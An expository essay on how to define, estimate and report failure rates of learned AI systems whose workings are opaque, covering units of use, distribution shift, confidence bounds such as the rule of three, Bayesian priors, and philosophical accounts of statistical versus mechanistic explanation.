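# Reporting failure rates of learned AI systems whose inner workings are not understood

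## What a failure rate is and what a report of one must state

A learned system is software whose behaviour comes from training on data, not from rules that a programmer wrote. Examples include spam filters, image classifiers, driving software and chatbots. People who build, buy or regulate such systems want to know how often they fail, which is usually expressed as a failure rate. A failure rate is the probability of a failure per stated unit of use (a query, a conversation, a task, a mile) under stated conditions. If a system fails once in twenty tries, an afternoon of testing gives a fair idea of the rate. The rate is harder to estimate when failures are so rare that a test may contain none. It is also harder to estimate when nobody can explain how the system produces its outputs, because most of the evidence then comes from counting failures.

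### Why the inner workings are obscure

*Reliability in Machine Learning*, by Grote, Genin and Sullivan, uses an email filter to describe the basic training procedure. Developers collect messages labeled "spam" or "not spam", and a training program searches a large family of mathematical functions for one that reproduces the labels well. In deep neural networks, the kind behind today's chatbots, that function contains millions or billions of numbers, which the program adjusts a little at a time. No programmer chose those numbers individually, and they come with no description of what each contributes.

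Pan, Hong and Xie (2026) point out in *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* that older "expert systems" worked from explicit rules that an engineer could inspect. A chatbot may print a chain of reasoning before its answer, but that reasoning can differ from the process that produced the answer. According to Grote and colleagues, no widely accepted mathematical account explains why and when deep networks do well on new data. The makers of a learned system therefore know how they trained it and how it scored, but usually know little about the rule it follows. That rule can be odd. A well-known image classifier told wolves from huskies by checking for snow in the background, which works only if the wolves are pictured in snow and the huskies are not.

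### The four parts of a failure rate

Suppose an airline wants to report how often its chatbot gives customers wrong information, as Air Canada's chatbot once did about bereavement fares. The airline must first specify what counts as a failure, the unit of use, the input distribution (how often different kinds of question reach the chatbot), and the exact version and settings of the system.

A failure is an output or action that meets a stated definition of unacceptable behaviour. *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* (2026) takes its definition from an international software standard, under which a system fails when it can no longer perform a required function or perform it within specified limits. A learned system doesn't come with such limits, so someone has to write them. If the airline's chatbot declines to answer and refers the customer to a human,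 Pan and colleagues would count that as a success when the system lacks support for an answer. They would also count a correct answer as a failure if it rests on unsound reasoning. A manager who pays for each phone call might score both cases the other way, which would change the failure rate without any change in the chatbot.

What counts as a failure also depends on the system's job. *Maximizing LLM Utility While Managing LLM Fallibility* (2026) discusses tests of GPT-4, a large language model (LLM) from 2023, on a block-stacking puzzle. An LLM is a network trained on text, like those behind chatbots. As a planner, GPT-4 produced a valid first plan for 40 of 100 problems, a failure rate of 60%. As a judge of plans, it had two failure rates: it accepted 38 of 45 invalid plans (84%) and rejected 1 of 55 valid ones (2%).

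The unit of use matters because the same behaviour gives different rates per message and per conversation. A rate of 1 in 1,000 per message becomes about 2% per conversation of twenty messages if failures are independent across messages. If failures cluster, fewer conversations contain one. A count without a unit of use is not a rate. Pan and colleagues illustrate this with 479 "disengagements" (exits from self-driving mode) from four companies' tests on California roads between 2017 and 2019. The companies rank in a different order by raw count than by disengagements per mile.

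The last two parts are easiest to see in a formula. Write $P(x)$ for the share of all inputs that are of kind $x$, and $p(x)$ for the probability that a given version of the system, with given settings, fails on an input of that kind. The failure rate is then

$$r = \sum_x P(x)\,p(x).$$

The GPT-4 judge's failure rate depends heavily on $P$. On 45 invalid and 55 valid plans, it gave 39 wrong verdicts. If 90% of the plans had been valid, the same error rates on valid and invalid plans would have produced a wrong verdict only about 10% of the time. Distribution shift is a difference between the inputs on which a rate was measured and the inputs to which it is applied. Grote and colleagues give the example of mutations in the COVID-19 virus, after which many early symptoms lost their predictive value. They also describe shifts that a system itself causes, as when an epidemic model's forecasts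 change the policies that shape the epidemic. An attacker who searches for inputs that trigger errors causes a particularly severe shift, because every input then comes from the part of the range where $p(x)$ is high.

Changing the system alters $p(x)$ instead. Pan and colleagues want reliability claims to be based on measurements of the exact configuration in use, and the affected parts to be retested whenever a prompt, model, tool or policy changes. A chatbot's configuration includes its "temperature", which controls how randomly it chooses each word. *PolicyGuard* (2026), a paper on checking contracts against company policies, reports that repeated calls with identical inputs gave different decisions even at temperature zero. So a single good answer to a question does not show that $p(x)$ is zero for that question. *Prioritizing Repeated LLM Evaluation for Hidden Failure Discovery* (2026)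 treats each response as one draw from a range of possible responses, so a prompt that passes a few tries may still fail on a later one.

### One set of answers, several rates

Because a model's answers can vary, a tester who runs each question several times can define success in more than one way. *Finding the Move Is Not Winning the Game* (2026) tested models on 119 positions in xiangqi, or Chinese chess, with three trials per position. In one test condition, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro succeeded in 22.1% of individual trials. It succeeded at least once in three trials on 38.7% of positions, and all three times on 5.9%. The same trials therefore give a failure rate of 78%, 61% or 94%, depending on the definition of success.

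The three figures also give some indication of how the failures are distributed across positions. If every position were equally hard and every try were independent, a 22.1% success rate would give at least one success in three tries on 53% of positions and three successes on about 1%. The measured figures are closer together, so some positions must be much easier for the model than others.

Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026), in *Humanity’s First Exam*, built a benchmark (a fixed set of test questions) around this difference. It has 544 prompts that most people find easy, such as counting the mugs in a picture that have no steam rising from them. The five best of 18 models answered 96% to 98% correctly on a single try, but averaged 86% when they had to be right consistently. Faisal (2026), in *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions*, explains that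 the prompts form 136 families of four close variants, and a model earns credit for a family only if it answers all four variants correctly on all four attempts, which takes sixteen correct answers. The best model, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, scored 97.8% on single tries and 92.4% on families.

If sixteen answers were independent and each had a 97.8% chance of being right, all sixteen would be right only about 70% of the time. Astra did far better because its errors are concentrated in a few families. A user whose work never involves the error-prone prompts may see almost no failures, while one who needs such a prompt every day will see many, so the average rate describes neither user well.

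Repeated runs also call for some care in the estimate. If a model answers a question correctly in $c$ of $n$ runs, the usual estimate of the chance that $k$ runs all succeed is

$$\binom{c}{k} \Big/ \binom{n}{k},$$

the share of all possible groups of $k$ runs that contain no error. Five successes in six runs give a single-run success rate of 83%. For four runs in a row the estimate is 5/15, or 33%.

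The exam's percentages do not measure how often these models fail on everyday questions. Kelly and colleagues kept a seed question only if at least one of five earlier models had got it wrong in four tries and the mistake would strike people as absurd. This is a sensible way to find weak spots, but it deliberately makes the input distribution unlike ordinary traffic. Visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers, so the exam's mix of images and text also affects the score. Faisal gives the human raters' accuracy on a single attempt as 90.8%, which should be compared with Astra's 97.8%, not its 92.4%.

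### Estimates, intervals and upper bounds

A tester cannot observe the failure rate directly and has to estimate it from failures in a sample. Suppose the airline draws 20,000 customer messages at random from a month's traffic and finds that the chatbot misstated a fare rule in 12 of its replies. The point estimate, or single best guess, is 12/20,000, which is 0.06% per message. According to Grote and colleagues, such an estimate can be trusted if the sample comes at random from the same distribution as future inputs and the developers did not use it to choose or tune the system. A system picked for doing well on certain examples will look better on those examples than it is. Under these conditions, an estimate from a large sample is unlikely to be far from the true rate, although it can be.

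An interval shows how far chance could have moved the estimate. For 12 failures in 20,000, a standard 95% interval runs from about 0.03% to 0.10%. The 95% means that if many testers drew samples and computed intervals this way, at least 95% of the intervals would contain the true rate. Often the tester only needs to know how high the failure rate could be, and then reports an upper bound, the highest rate still compatible with the data at a stated confidence level. Here it is just under 0.1%, or 1 in 1,000, at 95% confidence. Even a sample with no failures has an upper bound above zero, which matters when failures are rare.

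A rate measured on a small sample can be very imprecise. When *Finding the Move Is Not Winning the Game* recomputed Gemini's 22.1% rate on random subsets of ten positions, the middle 95% of results ranged from 3.3% to 43.3%.

An interval also depends on what the tester wants to generalise to. *New Report*, published by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology in February 2026, distinguishes accuracy on a benchmark's fixed questions from accuracy on the wider population of similar questions. Intervals for the second are wider because they also account for chance in which questions were included in the benchmark. The difference between two models can therefore be statistically significant on the fixed set but not on the wider population. Neither interval accounts for distribution shift or mistakes in labelling the outputs, so a narrow interval does not show that the rate was measured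 on the right inputs.

The airline's report could then fit into one sentence: in a random sample of 20,000 customer messages from June, the chatbot (with its version number, instructions and temperature) stated a fare rule that the airline does not have in 12 replies, or 0.06% per message, with a 95% interval of 0.03% to 0.10%. A reader would also want to know who labelled the replies and how. Reports in this form are not yet routine. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, from January 2026, describes consistent evaluation practices as "only beginning to emerge". Official guidance published since then covers some of what such a report needs. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), written for outside testers by the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of nine countries and the European Union, calls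 for a precise definition of what a test measures and for test conditions close to real use. It does not cover the interpretation of results or tests of how likely a model is to behave in a certain way, a category that includes many failure rates.

### Rare failures at scale

Suppose a failure has a probability of one in a million per query. Over a billion queries the expected number of failures is

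$$10^{-6} \times 10^{9} = 1{,}000.$$

A widely used system can receive a billion queries. OpenAI has more than a billion active users, according to BNN Bloomberg's *OpenAI says has more than 1 billion active users* (2026), and one message from each would be enough. Anthropic's *Forecasting rare language model behaviors* contrasts tests on thousands of examples with deployments that may handle billions of queries a day. If a system fails on one query in a million, a test of 10,000 queries has about a 1% chance of containing any failure. The developer would most likely see no failures in the test and then about a thousand over a billion queries in use, with no change in the system or its inputs.

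How serious a thousand failures are depends on what they are. A thousand working recipes for a poison would do far more harm than a thousand misspelt city names. Pan and colleagues therefore multiply the probability of a violation by its expected severity. They warn that when systems act on their own, most failures are harmless and a few are catastrophic. The average severity then depends heavily on those few, which a test is unlikely to include.

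### Calibrated reports

When a developer publishes a failure rate before release, others can later check it against what happened. A single forecast is hard to judge this way because chance alone can make a good forecast look bad, but a series of forecasts is easier to judge. Reports are calibrated when, across a series of them, the reported probabilities match the frequencies later observed.

Suppose a developer forecasts that each of ten unwanted behaviours will occur in 1 of every 1,000 conversations. After release, staff check 10,000 conversations for each behaviour, 100,000 checks in all. If the forecasts are calibrated, the checks should find about 100 failures. The counts for individual behaviours would scatter around ten, so a six or a fourteen would be unsurprising. A total of 400 would show that the forecasts had been too low by a factor of four. Calibrated forecasts can still fail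 to distinguish common behaviours from rarer ones. The total would also be near 100 if five behaviours had a true rate of 1 in 2,000 and the other five had a true rate of 3 in 2,000, but the developer would not have known which were more common.

The calibration of a reported failure rate is separate from the calibration of a model's confidence in its individual answers. A chatbot that attaches "90% sure" to some of its answers is well calibrated if nine in ten of those answers are right. *Humanity's Last Exam* (Phan, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) tested the leading models of the time on 3,000 expert-written questions and found low accuracy and poor calibration. A tester could still have published a well-calibrated failure rate for those models, because a system that is overconfident and usually wrong can be wrong at a steady, measurable rate.

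A tester can do all of this without looking inside the network. A statistical explanation of failures identifies the factors that change their probability, for example that a classifier mistakes huskies for wolves more often in snow. It does not describe how the system produces the mistake. A mechanistic explanation describes the system's parts, what they do and how they are organised. Philosophers disagree about whether trust in a failure rate requires a mechanistic explanation.

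## Whether a rate can be justified without knowing the mechanism

Suppose a company reports that its chatbot fails on 0.099% of the prompts users send. A reader could ask why they should believe the figure, why the rate is 0.099% and not ten times higher, or why the chatbot failed on one particular prompt. Justifying a rate, explaining a rate and explaining a single failure are separate tasks, and much of the dispute over mechanisms comes from people having different tasks in mind.

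In *Aspects of Scientific Explanation* (1965), the philosopher Carl Hempel distinguished reasons to believe a statement from explanations of why it is true. In one of his examples, a list of past coin tosses gives good grounds for predicting the share of heads in the next thousand tosses but does not explain that share. Similarly, a count of chatbot failures in a random sample can justify a failure rate without explaining why the failures occur.

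The prediction assumes that future prompts come from the same distribution as the tested ones, which past results alone cannot establish. A failure rate of 0.099% is also a claim about prompts that nobody has sent yet. Hempel gives the similar example of a regular four-sided die, which has a one in four chance of landing on a given face even if someone destroys it before anyone throws it.

### Hempel's statistical explanations

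Hempel recognised two kinds of statistical explanation. In a deductive-statistical explanation, one probability follows mathematically from others. For example, if a coin lands heads half the time and the tosses are independent, the probability of heads is still one half after a long run of heads.

An inductive-statistical explanation explains a single event. In Hempel's example, John Jones recovers from a streptococcus infection after taking penicillin. The premises are that Jones had the infection and took the drug, and that such patients recover with a probability close to 1. These premises make his recovery very likely but do not guarantee it. On Hempel's account, they explain the recovery because they give good reason to expect it.

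Hempel's model requires the premises to make the outcome highly probable, so it can explain the chatbot's successes but not a rare failure like last Tuesday's. If such prompts fail 0.9% of the time, the premises give good reason to expect a correct answer.

### Factors that change the probability

High probability is not enough for an explanation either. In *Statistical Explanation*, Salmon (1971) describes a man who takes vitamin C and recovers from a cold within a week. Almost all colds clear up within a week of taking vitamin C, so the case fits Hempel's pattern, but almost all clear up that quickly without it too. Salmon also describes a man who takes his wife's birth control pills and does not become pregnant, though he could not have become pregnant anyway. A company that credits its chatbot's low failure rate to a new safety filter could be making the same mistake, unless the rate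 is higher without the filter.

Salmon therefore asks whether a factor changes the probability. Within a class $A$, a factor $C$ is statistically relevant to an outcome $B$ if

$$P(B \mid A, C) \neq P(B \mid A).$$

Under this model, one explains an outcome by giving its probability in the whole class, dividing the class into groups, giving the probability for each group, and identifying the group to which the case belongs. Each group must be homogeneous, meaning that no further factor identifiable without already knowing the outcomes would split it into parts with different probabilities.

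Suppose long prompts make up 10% of the chatbot's use and fail 0.9% of the time, while short prompts fail 0.01% of the time. The overall rate is

$$0.10 \times 0.9\% + 0.90 \times 0.01\% = 0.099\%.$$

Prompt length is statistically relevant, since a long prompt is 90 times as likely to fail as a short one. Dividing prompts by length also explains the overall failure rate in Hempel's deductive sense, because 0.099% follows from the failure rates of the two groups and the share of prompts in each. Long prompts account for about 91% of the failures.

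If users start pasting in whole documents and long prompts rise to half of all use, the rate becomes

$$0.50 \times 0.9\% + 0.50 \times 0.01\% = 0.455\%.$$

Without knowing what happens inside the network, the company can forecast that the rate will become 4.6 times as high, provided that long prompts still fail 0.9% of the time and short ones 0.01%.

The division helps much less in explaining last Tuesday's failure. If the two groups are homogeneous, Salmon's model counts the failure as explained once the company reports the group rates and the fact that the prompt was long, even if the failure was improbable. (Salmon (1977) later suggested that Hempel could also drop the high-probability requirement by treating an explanation as a statement of how strongly the premises support the outcome.) But the same facts would explain a success on the same prompt equally well. According to the Stanford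 Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *20th Century Theories of Scientific Explanation*, Salmon accepted this consequence but acknowledged that many people would find it unintuitive.

Salmon's measure of how uneven a class is equals four times the variance of the group probabilities across the members of the class, and ranges from 0 to 1. Dividing the prompts by length gives a value of about 0.00003. Because failures are so rare, even a perfect division, with every failing prompt in one group and every other prompt in another, would give only about 0.004. Length therefore accounts for less than 1% of the variation between prompts that fail and prompts that do not, although it accounts for most of the overall rate.

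### When the rates within groups change

The forecast of 0.455% can be wrong even if the chatbot stays the same. Suppose half of the long prompts contain a pasted table and no short prompt does. The chatbot fails on 1.79% of prompts with a table and 0.01% of all others, long or short. Its average failure rate on long prompts is then 0.9%, the same as before.

If long prompts rise to half of all use and the new ones all come from novelists who paste in chapters without tables, the overall rate stays at 0.099%. If the new ones all come from accountants who paste in tables, the rate rises to 0.81%. The forecast based on length is far too high in the first case and far too low in the second.

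Salmon, borrowing a term from the philosopher Hans Reichenbach, would say that tables "screen off" length. A factor $D$ screens off $C$ if $C$ makes no further difference to the probability once one takes $D$ into account:

$$P(B \mid A, C, D) = P(B \mid A, D) \neq P(B \mid A, C).$$

His example is a barometer. A sudden drop in its reading makes a storm more likely, but once forecasters know that atmospheric pressure has dropped across the region, the reading adds nothing to the forecast. Similarly, a company that discovered the effect of tables could group inputs by whether they contain tables instead of by length, again without looking inside the network.

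Dividing the prompts into better groups may still not identify the causes of failure. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains, different causal arrangements can produce the same pattern of probabilities. For example, a chatbot might fail more often on long prompts because tables both lengthen prompts and cause failures, or because its interface converts long texts into tables, which then cause failures. The statistics could be identical, but asking users to write less would reduce failures only if the interface was creating the tables.

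### Which grouping is the right one

A single prompt may be long, contain a table, be in Portuguese and arrive at night, and each description puts it in a class with its own failure rate. Philosophers call this the reference class problem. *Hempel's ambiguity* (Coffa, 1974) illustrates it with a man named Jones who is both a Texan and a philosopher. If most Texans are millionaires and most philosophers are not, two sets of true premises support opposite conclusions about whether Jones is a millionaire.

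Reichenbach advised using the narrowest class with reliable statistics. Salmon points out that a narrower class usually contains fewer cases, so its statistics tend to be less reliable. He recommends the broadest homogeneous class instead, which means dividing a class wherever the division changes the probability and nowhere else. To estimate a man's chance of living another ten years, one would consider his age, his work as a steeplejack and his advanced lung cancer, but not his eye colour.

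This rule is hard to apply to a chatbot because prompts can be grouped in so many ways. Twenty yes-or-no features define about a million groups. In a test of 20,000 random prompts, the company in the example would expect 18 failures on long prompts and about 2 on short ones. Those failures are enough to show that length matters, but far too few to compare rates across a hundred smaller groups. Salmon calls a class "epistemically homogeneous" when people suspect that it contains relevant divisions but do not know how to make them. Most groups in reports on learned systems are probably homogeneous only in this weak sense.

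If a system always gives the same output to the same prompt, each prompt either always fails or never fails, so the only truly homogeneous classes of prompts have failure rates of 0 or 1. A failure rate of 0.9% for long prompts therefore depends on which long prompts people send as well as on how the system handles them. The rate can still be accurate and useful, but the company has to watch for changes in which long prompts people send, as well as in how many.

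### What a mechanism adds

Probabilities also don't show how a failure happens. Machamer, Darden and Craver (2000), in *Thinking about Mechanisms*, based their account of explanation on neurobiology and molecular biology. They define a mechanism as entities and activities organised so that they regularly produce a change from a starting condition to a finishing one. For example, when one nerve cell signals to another, the first releases molecules that cross a gap, bind to receptors on the second and change its electrical state. An explanation describes these steps, and it is incomplete if nobody can describe one of them. Machamer and colleagues accept that statistical relations are useful for describing mechanisms, but they find a description in terms of inputs, outputs and changing properties alone "artificial and impoverished".

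A hypothetical mechanistic explanation for the chatbot might be that one part of the network carries the company's instructions forward as the network processes a prompt. When the prompt includes a table, this part picks up the table's many short cells instead, because they resemble instructions, and the answer breaks the company's rules. Engineers who had confirmed these steps in last Tuesday's case would know how that failure happened, which they could not learn from any set of group rates.

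They would also have some guidance about new conditions. A chapter of a novel should be harmless, while a long list of short commands might cause the same trouble as a table. Machamer and colleagues hold that a mechanism always or usually works the same way under the same conditions, and so supports claims about what would happen if something were different. Anyone who applies a measured rate to new conditions relies on such claims.

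Knowing the mechanism can explain a single failure very well, but it would not give the company its failure rate. The engineers would still need to find out how often users paste in tables and how often the network then picks up the wrong text. A random sample can establish the rate without explaining any of the failures. Salmon himself came to think that probabilities were not enough for explanation, and in 1984 he proposed a new account based on causal processes and their interactions.

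### The case for trusting a track record

A prominent defence of relying on systems that nobody fully understands is computational reliabilism. Juan Durán and Nico Formanek developed it in 2018 for computer simulations, and Durán and Karin Jongsma applied it to medical AI in 2021. As Grote and colleagues describe the view, people are justified in trusting a system's outputs if it has a history of producing correct ones. Four safeguards help to establish that the process is reliable:

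- formal checks and results on benchmarks
- tests under varied conditions
- a history of successful and unsuccessful uses, judged by the standards of the field
- the judgement of relevant experts

None of these requires anyone to know how the system reaches a particular output.

The ethicist Alex John London made a similar case from medicine in *Artificial Intelligence and Black-Box Medical Decisions* (2019). Doctors prescribed aspirin for most of a century before anyone understood how it relieves pain, and they prescribe lithium as a mood stabiliser although its mechanism remains uncertain. They justified using both drugs by their effects on patients. London also points out that theories about how diseases and treatments work are often incomplete or wrong. A treatment with good trial results and no explanation may therefore deserve more trust than one supported only by a plausible mechanism.

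The comparison with drug trials works well for justifying a rate, because a trial also counts outcomes in a sample. The comparison gives less support for applying the rate elsewhere. A drug's chemical composition stays the same from year to year, and human bodies change slowly. A chatbot can have a new version within months and a new group of users within days, so its track record may come from a version and inputs that are no longer in use.

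Grote and colleagues raise a different problem, suggesting that computational reliabilism may presuppose the understanding of AI systems that it is meant to provide. Some of its safeguards depend on a field's standards and experts, which assumes that the field already knows how to use such systems well. In criminal justice, for example, people still disagree about how far a judge should rely on an algorithm's estimate of risk.

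The reference class problem arises here too, since a history of correct outputs always covers a limited range of cases. Stefan Buijsman, whose work Grote and colleagues discuss, argues that a process need only be reliable in circumstances sufficiently similar to the present one. This standard is reasonable, but applying it requires a way to measure similarity. Prompt length, for example, would be a poor measure because it would have grouped the novelists with the accountants.

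### Why a good record may not carry over

In one case, accurate statistics about pneumonia patients could have led to deaths. *How Values Shape the Machine Learning Opacity Problem* (Sullivan, 2022) describes how researchers built models to predict which patients had a low risk of dying and could recover at home. A neural network was the most accurate. A more interpretable model, trained on the same data, contained a rule that patients with asthma had a low risk of death. The rule fit the data only because hospitals had placed those patients in intensive care immediately. The researchers inferred that the neural network had probably learned the same pattern, so they did not deploy the network.

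Testing the network on more records from the same hospitals would not have exposed the problem, because the asthma patients in those records would have received intensive care too. The death rate for asthma patients was correct, but it would have changed as soon as doctors sent those patients home. To find the problem, the researchers needed a list of the factors that a similar model used and knowledge of how hospitals treat asthma, but they did not need to trace the network's internal steps.

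In *Interpreting Causality in the Health Sciences* (2007), Federica Russo and Jon Williamson argued that medical researchers need evidence of both a mechanism and a statistical association to establish that one thing causes another. An association may come from a hidden common cause, and a plausible mechanism may have too little effect to matter. The Russo-Williamson thesis concerns causal claims, so it applies to the claim that a safety filter lowered the failure rate, but not to a bare report that 0.099% of last month's prompts failed.

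One reply is that the company could switch the filter off for a random half of its prompts and compare the failure rates. If the rate were clearly lower with the filter on, that would be strong evidence that the filter worked on that month's prompts, even if nobody knew how. It would be less certain that the filter would work as well on next year's prompts. Knowing how the filter works would give the company some reason to expect the same effect, and so would repeating the experiment.

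Kästner and Crook (2024) argue in *Explaining AI through mechanistic interpretability* that track records are not enough for safety. Because nobody can test a system on every possible input, they want researchers to find out how the parts of a trained network work together. In one of their examples, CLIP, a model that matches images with text, classified an apple as a phone after someone stuck a paper label reading "phone" on it. They say ordinary reliability testing would not have made this mistake foreseeable. Researchers who examined the network found units that responded both to images of a thing and to its written name, which made the mistake easy to explain and predict.

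In Kästner and Crook's main case study, researchers worked out how InceptionV1, an image classifier, detects curves. The relevant part of the network spans five layers and about 50,000 adjustable numbers. To check their account, they set the numbers by hand in a copy of the curve detector, and it responded to test images much as the original did. This is good evidence that they understood that part of the network, but it does not give the classifier's failure rate, which depends on many other parts and on the images people submit.

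The CLIP research helps less directly in estimating a failure rate. It shows testers a division they could easily overlook, between objects with written labels and objects without them. Testers can then measure the failure rate in each group and how common labelled objects are. Kästner and Crook accept that mechanistic research will not precisely predict a system's effects in a particular setting with its own mix of data. Even researchers who try to estimate failure rates from a network's weights have to assume an input distribution.

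Explanations of a network can also be wrong. Grote and colleagues report that leading tools for explaining the outputs of learned systems sometimes disagree, and that attackers can fool these tools. An engineer who uses such a tool to judge a system's reliability needs to know how reliable the tool is.

### Whether these accounts fit neural networks

Hempel, Salmon and the mechanists developed their accounts of explanation for things like infections, storms and cells. In 2021 Adrian Erasmus, Tyler Brunet and Eyal Fisher argued that Hempel's models, Salmon's later causal account and the mechanist account also apply to neural networks. Páez quotes their argument at length in *Axe the X in XAI* and rejects it.

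Erasmus and colleagues hold that an explanation is still an explanation when it is made more complex. Someone could deduce the label an image classifier gives a picture from an enormous list of premises: every weight in the classifier (the numbers set in training), the rule for choosing a label, and the values of the picture's pixels. For Hempel's inductive-statistical model, they propose explaining the network's accuracy rate instead of a single output. Details of the training process would serve as statistical laws, and facts about the training data would be the other premises.

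Páez replies that a list of weights describes particular facts about one network and lacks the generality of a law. He also argues that the mechanist account does not fit, because a neural network is a mathematical structure and only the computer hardware contains physical causes. As for the statistical model, a high success rate on pictures of cats gives good reason to expect a correct answer on the next one but does not explain how the network reaches it.

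Páez is right that a success rate does not explain an individual output. His further claim that nobody can verify which weights produced an output is less convincing. It relies on the fact that many different sets of weights can fit the same data equally well, but a developer does not have to infer the weights from the data because they are stored in a file. Kästner and Crook count complete knowledge of the weights among the advantages AI researchers have over neuroscientists.

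Páez also objects that Erasmus and colleagues have changed the purpose of Hempel's inductive-statistical model, which Hempel meant to explain individual events. This is true, but Hempel's deductive-statistical model is meant to explain rates. The chatbot's 0.099% rate can be explained this way, since it follows from the group rates and the mix of prompts. An explanation starting from the training process would need laws connecting training to accuracy, and Páez notes that Erasmus and colleagues do not say what those laws are.

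Páez would rather speak of understanding, which he ties to success in using a system. On one version of this idea, people understand something to the extent that they can correctly infer what would happen under different conditions, so understanding comes in degrees. A company that knows only the effect of length can forecast some changes in its system's failure rate, and a company that also knows the effect of tables can forecast more.

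### Why the stakes matter

How much evidence a reported failure rate needs depends partly on what happens if the rate is wrong. Philosophers use the term "inductive risk" for the risk of error in accepting or rejecting a claim. Sullivan (2022), in *Inductive risk, understanding, and opaque machine learning models*, argues that greater inductive risk calls for both more validation against the outside world and more transparency about a model's inferences.

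If the chatbot's failures are misspelt city names, the company can reasonably plan around the forecast of 0.455% and correct it later. If they are wrong drug doses, the company should test long prompts from the new users before relying on the forecast. It should also try to find out why long prompts lead to errors.

In *How Values Shape the Machine Learning Opacity Problem*, Sullivan argues that what matters most is which high-level features a model relies on and how well outside evidence connects those features to what it is supposed to predict. The transparency Sullivan asks for therefore need not cover every internal step. In the pneumonia case, the crucial feature was asthma, and the outside evidence was that asthma patients had received intensive care.

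Whether a statistical explanation is adequate also depends on the kind of decision. Sullivan compares COMPAS, a tool that US courts have used in sentencing and parole decisions, with an imaginary model that selects patients for extra cancer screening. Suppose both use a person's zip code. A patient can accept being screened because cancer is more common in the area. A prisoner who loses a chance of parole because reoffending is more common there can fairly object that the decision should depend on what he or she would do. The statistics may be equally accurate in both cases, but only the patient has received an adequate explanation.

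## What testing can show when few or no failures occur

Companies usually estimate a system's failure rate by testing it, and these tests often find no serious failures. A test without failures still limits how high the rate can plausibly be, and the limit is easy to calculate.

### The rule of three

Suppose the airline tests its chatbot on 1,000 randomly drawn customer messages and finds no invented fare rules. If the chatbot fails on each message with probability $p$, independently of the others, the chance of seeing no failures in $n$ messages is $(1-p)^n$. For 1,000 messages, that chance is about 4 in 100,000 if the failure rate is 1%, and 37% if it is 0.1%. The test result is therefore strong evidence against a failure rate of 1% but is consistent with a rate of 0.1%.

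The 95% upper bound is the rate at which a clean test would have only a 5% chance of happening:

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05.$$

Taking natural logarithms of both sides gives

$$n \ln(1-p) = \ln 0.05 \approx -3.$$

When $p$ is small, $\ln(1-p)$ is very close to $-p$, so

$$p \approx \frac{3}{n}.$$

If a system has no failures in n independent tests, the 95% upper confidence bound on its failure rate is about 3/n. Statisticians call this the rule of three. For 1,000 tests without a failure, the rule gives 0.3%, and the exact bound is 0.299%. For 99% confidence, the 3 becomes 4.6. In *Confidence intervals for maximum unseen probabilities, with application to sequential sampling design*, Colombi, Beraha and colleagues (2026) credit a 1983 article by Hanley and Lippman-Hand with the classic warning that zero observed events do not mean zero risk. Medical authors later asked surgeons and others to report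 upper bounds for complications that had not yet occurred.

The same reasoning works when a few failures occur. The upper bound is the failure rate at which there would be a 5% chance of seeing the observed number of failures or fewer. It is about $4.7/n$ after one failure, $6.3/n$ after two and $7.8/n$ after three. A single failure in the airline's 1,000 messages would have raised the bound from 0.3% to about 0.47%.

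To bound the failure rate at one in a million, the airline would need about three million tests without a failure. That result is likely only if the chatbot's true failure rate is much lower than one in a million. Three million tests would all pass only 5% of the time if the true rate were exactly one in a million, and 74% of the time if it were one in ten million.

A test with no failures can be strong evidence about a common failure but almost no evidence about a rare one, and an upper bound does not show how much the result should change anyone's mind. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, calculates this for AdvBench, a public set of 520 harmful requests, by comparing two possible failure rates, one half the other. If the two rates are 1% and 0.5%, a test with no failures makes the odds of the higher rate about 14 times smaller. If they are 0.1% and 0.05%,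 the odds fall by only about a quarter, and at one in 100,000 they hardly change.

Kaur also calculates that at the 1% rate, seeing no failures is stronger evidence than seeing one. This is correct, but a single failure in 520 prompts also favours the lower rate, because a 1% rate would produce about five.

### One clean test, several numbers

The airline could summarise its 1,000 clean tests in several ways, and all of them are standard.

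| Method | Best estimate | 95% upper limit |
|---|---|---|
| Simple count | 0 | 0.30% |
| Bayesian, uniform prior | 0.10% | 0.30% |
| Bayesian, Jeffreys prior | 0.05% | 0.19% |

A Bayesian analysis starts with a prior, which is a probability distribution over the possible failure rates before the test. The results turn it into a posterior, the distribution after the test. The uniform prior treats every rate between 0 and 100% as equally likely. The Jeffreys prior, a common default, puts more weight near 0 and near 100%. After $k$ failures in $n$ tests, the posterior mean is

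$$\frac{k+a}{n+2a},$$

with $a = 1$ for the uniform prior and $a = 1/2$ for the Jeffreys prior. The Jeffreys prior therefore has the same effect on the mean as half a failure and half a success added to the data.

The choice of prior hardly matters when there are plenty of failures. For the 12 failures in 20,000 messages discussed earlier, the two priors give estimates of 0.065% and 0.062%. With no failures, one prior gives twice the estimate of the other, because only the prior raises the estimate above zero.

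Neither default prior describes what anyone believes about a chatbot. Both have a mean of 50%, which would mean the airline expected half of the answers to be wrong. The uniform prior gives only a 0.1% probability that the failure rate is below 0.1%, and the Jeffreys prior gives 2%.

The two kinds of 95% limit also mean different things. The limit from the simple count describes the test procedure. If the true rate were above 0.3%, fewer than 5% of such tests would have no failures. The Bayesian limit means that this chatbot's failure rate is below the limit with 95% probability, but only for someone who accepts the prior. Zhao, Robu and colleagues (2019), in *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing*, warn that with few or no failures, a prior chosen for mathematical convenience can lead to dangerously unsound conclusions.

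A report of a clean test should therefore give the number of tests and the number of failures, so that readers can apply their own prior. If it gives a Bayesian figure, it should name the prior, give the evidence for it, say whether the testers chose it before they saw the results, and show the answer under at least one reasonable alternative. Without these details, readers could mistake "an estimated failure rate of 0.05%" after a clean test of 1,000 messages for a measurement, when it comes from a prior that adds half a failure and one message to the data (0.5 / 1,001).

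### Why testing alone cannot establish extremely low rates

Engineers who certify aircraft software met this problem long before chatbots. A frequently quoted requirement for civil airliners is fewer than one catastrophic failure condition per billion hours of operation. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, asked how much failure-free running would justify belief in such a figure. They started from a prior that treats all failure rates per hour as equally likely. After $t_0$ hours without a failure, the probability of a further $t$ hours without one is then

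$$\frac{t_0}{t_0 + t}.$$

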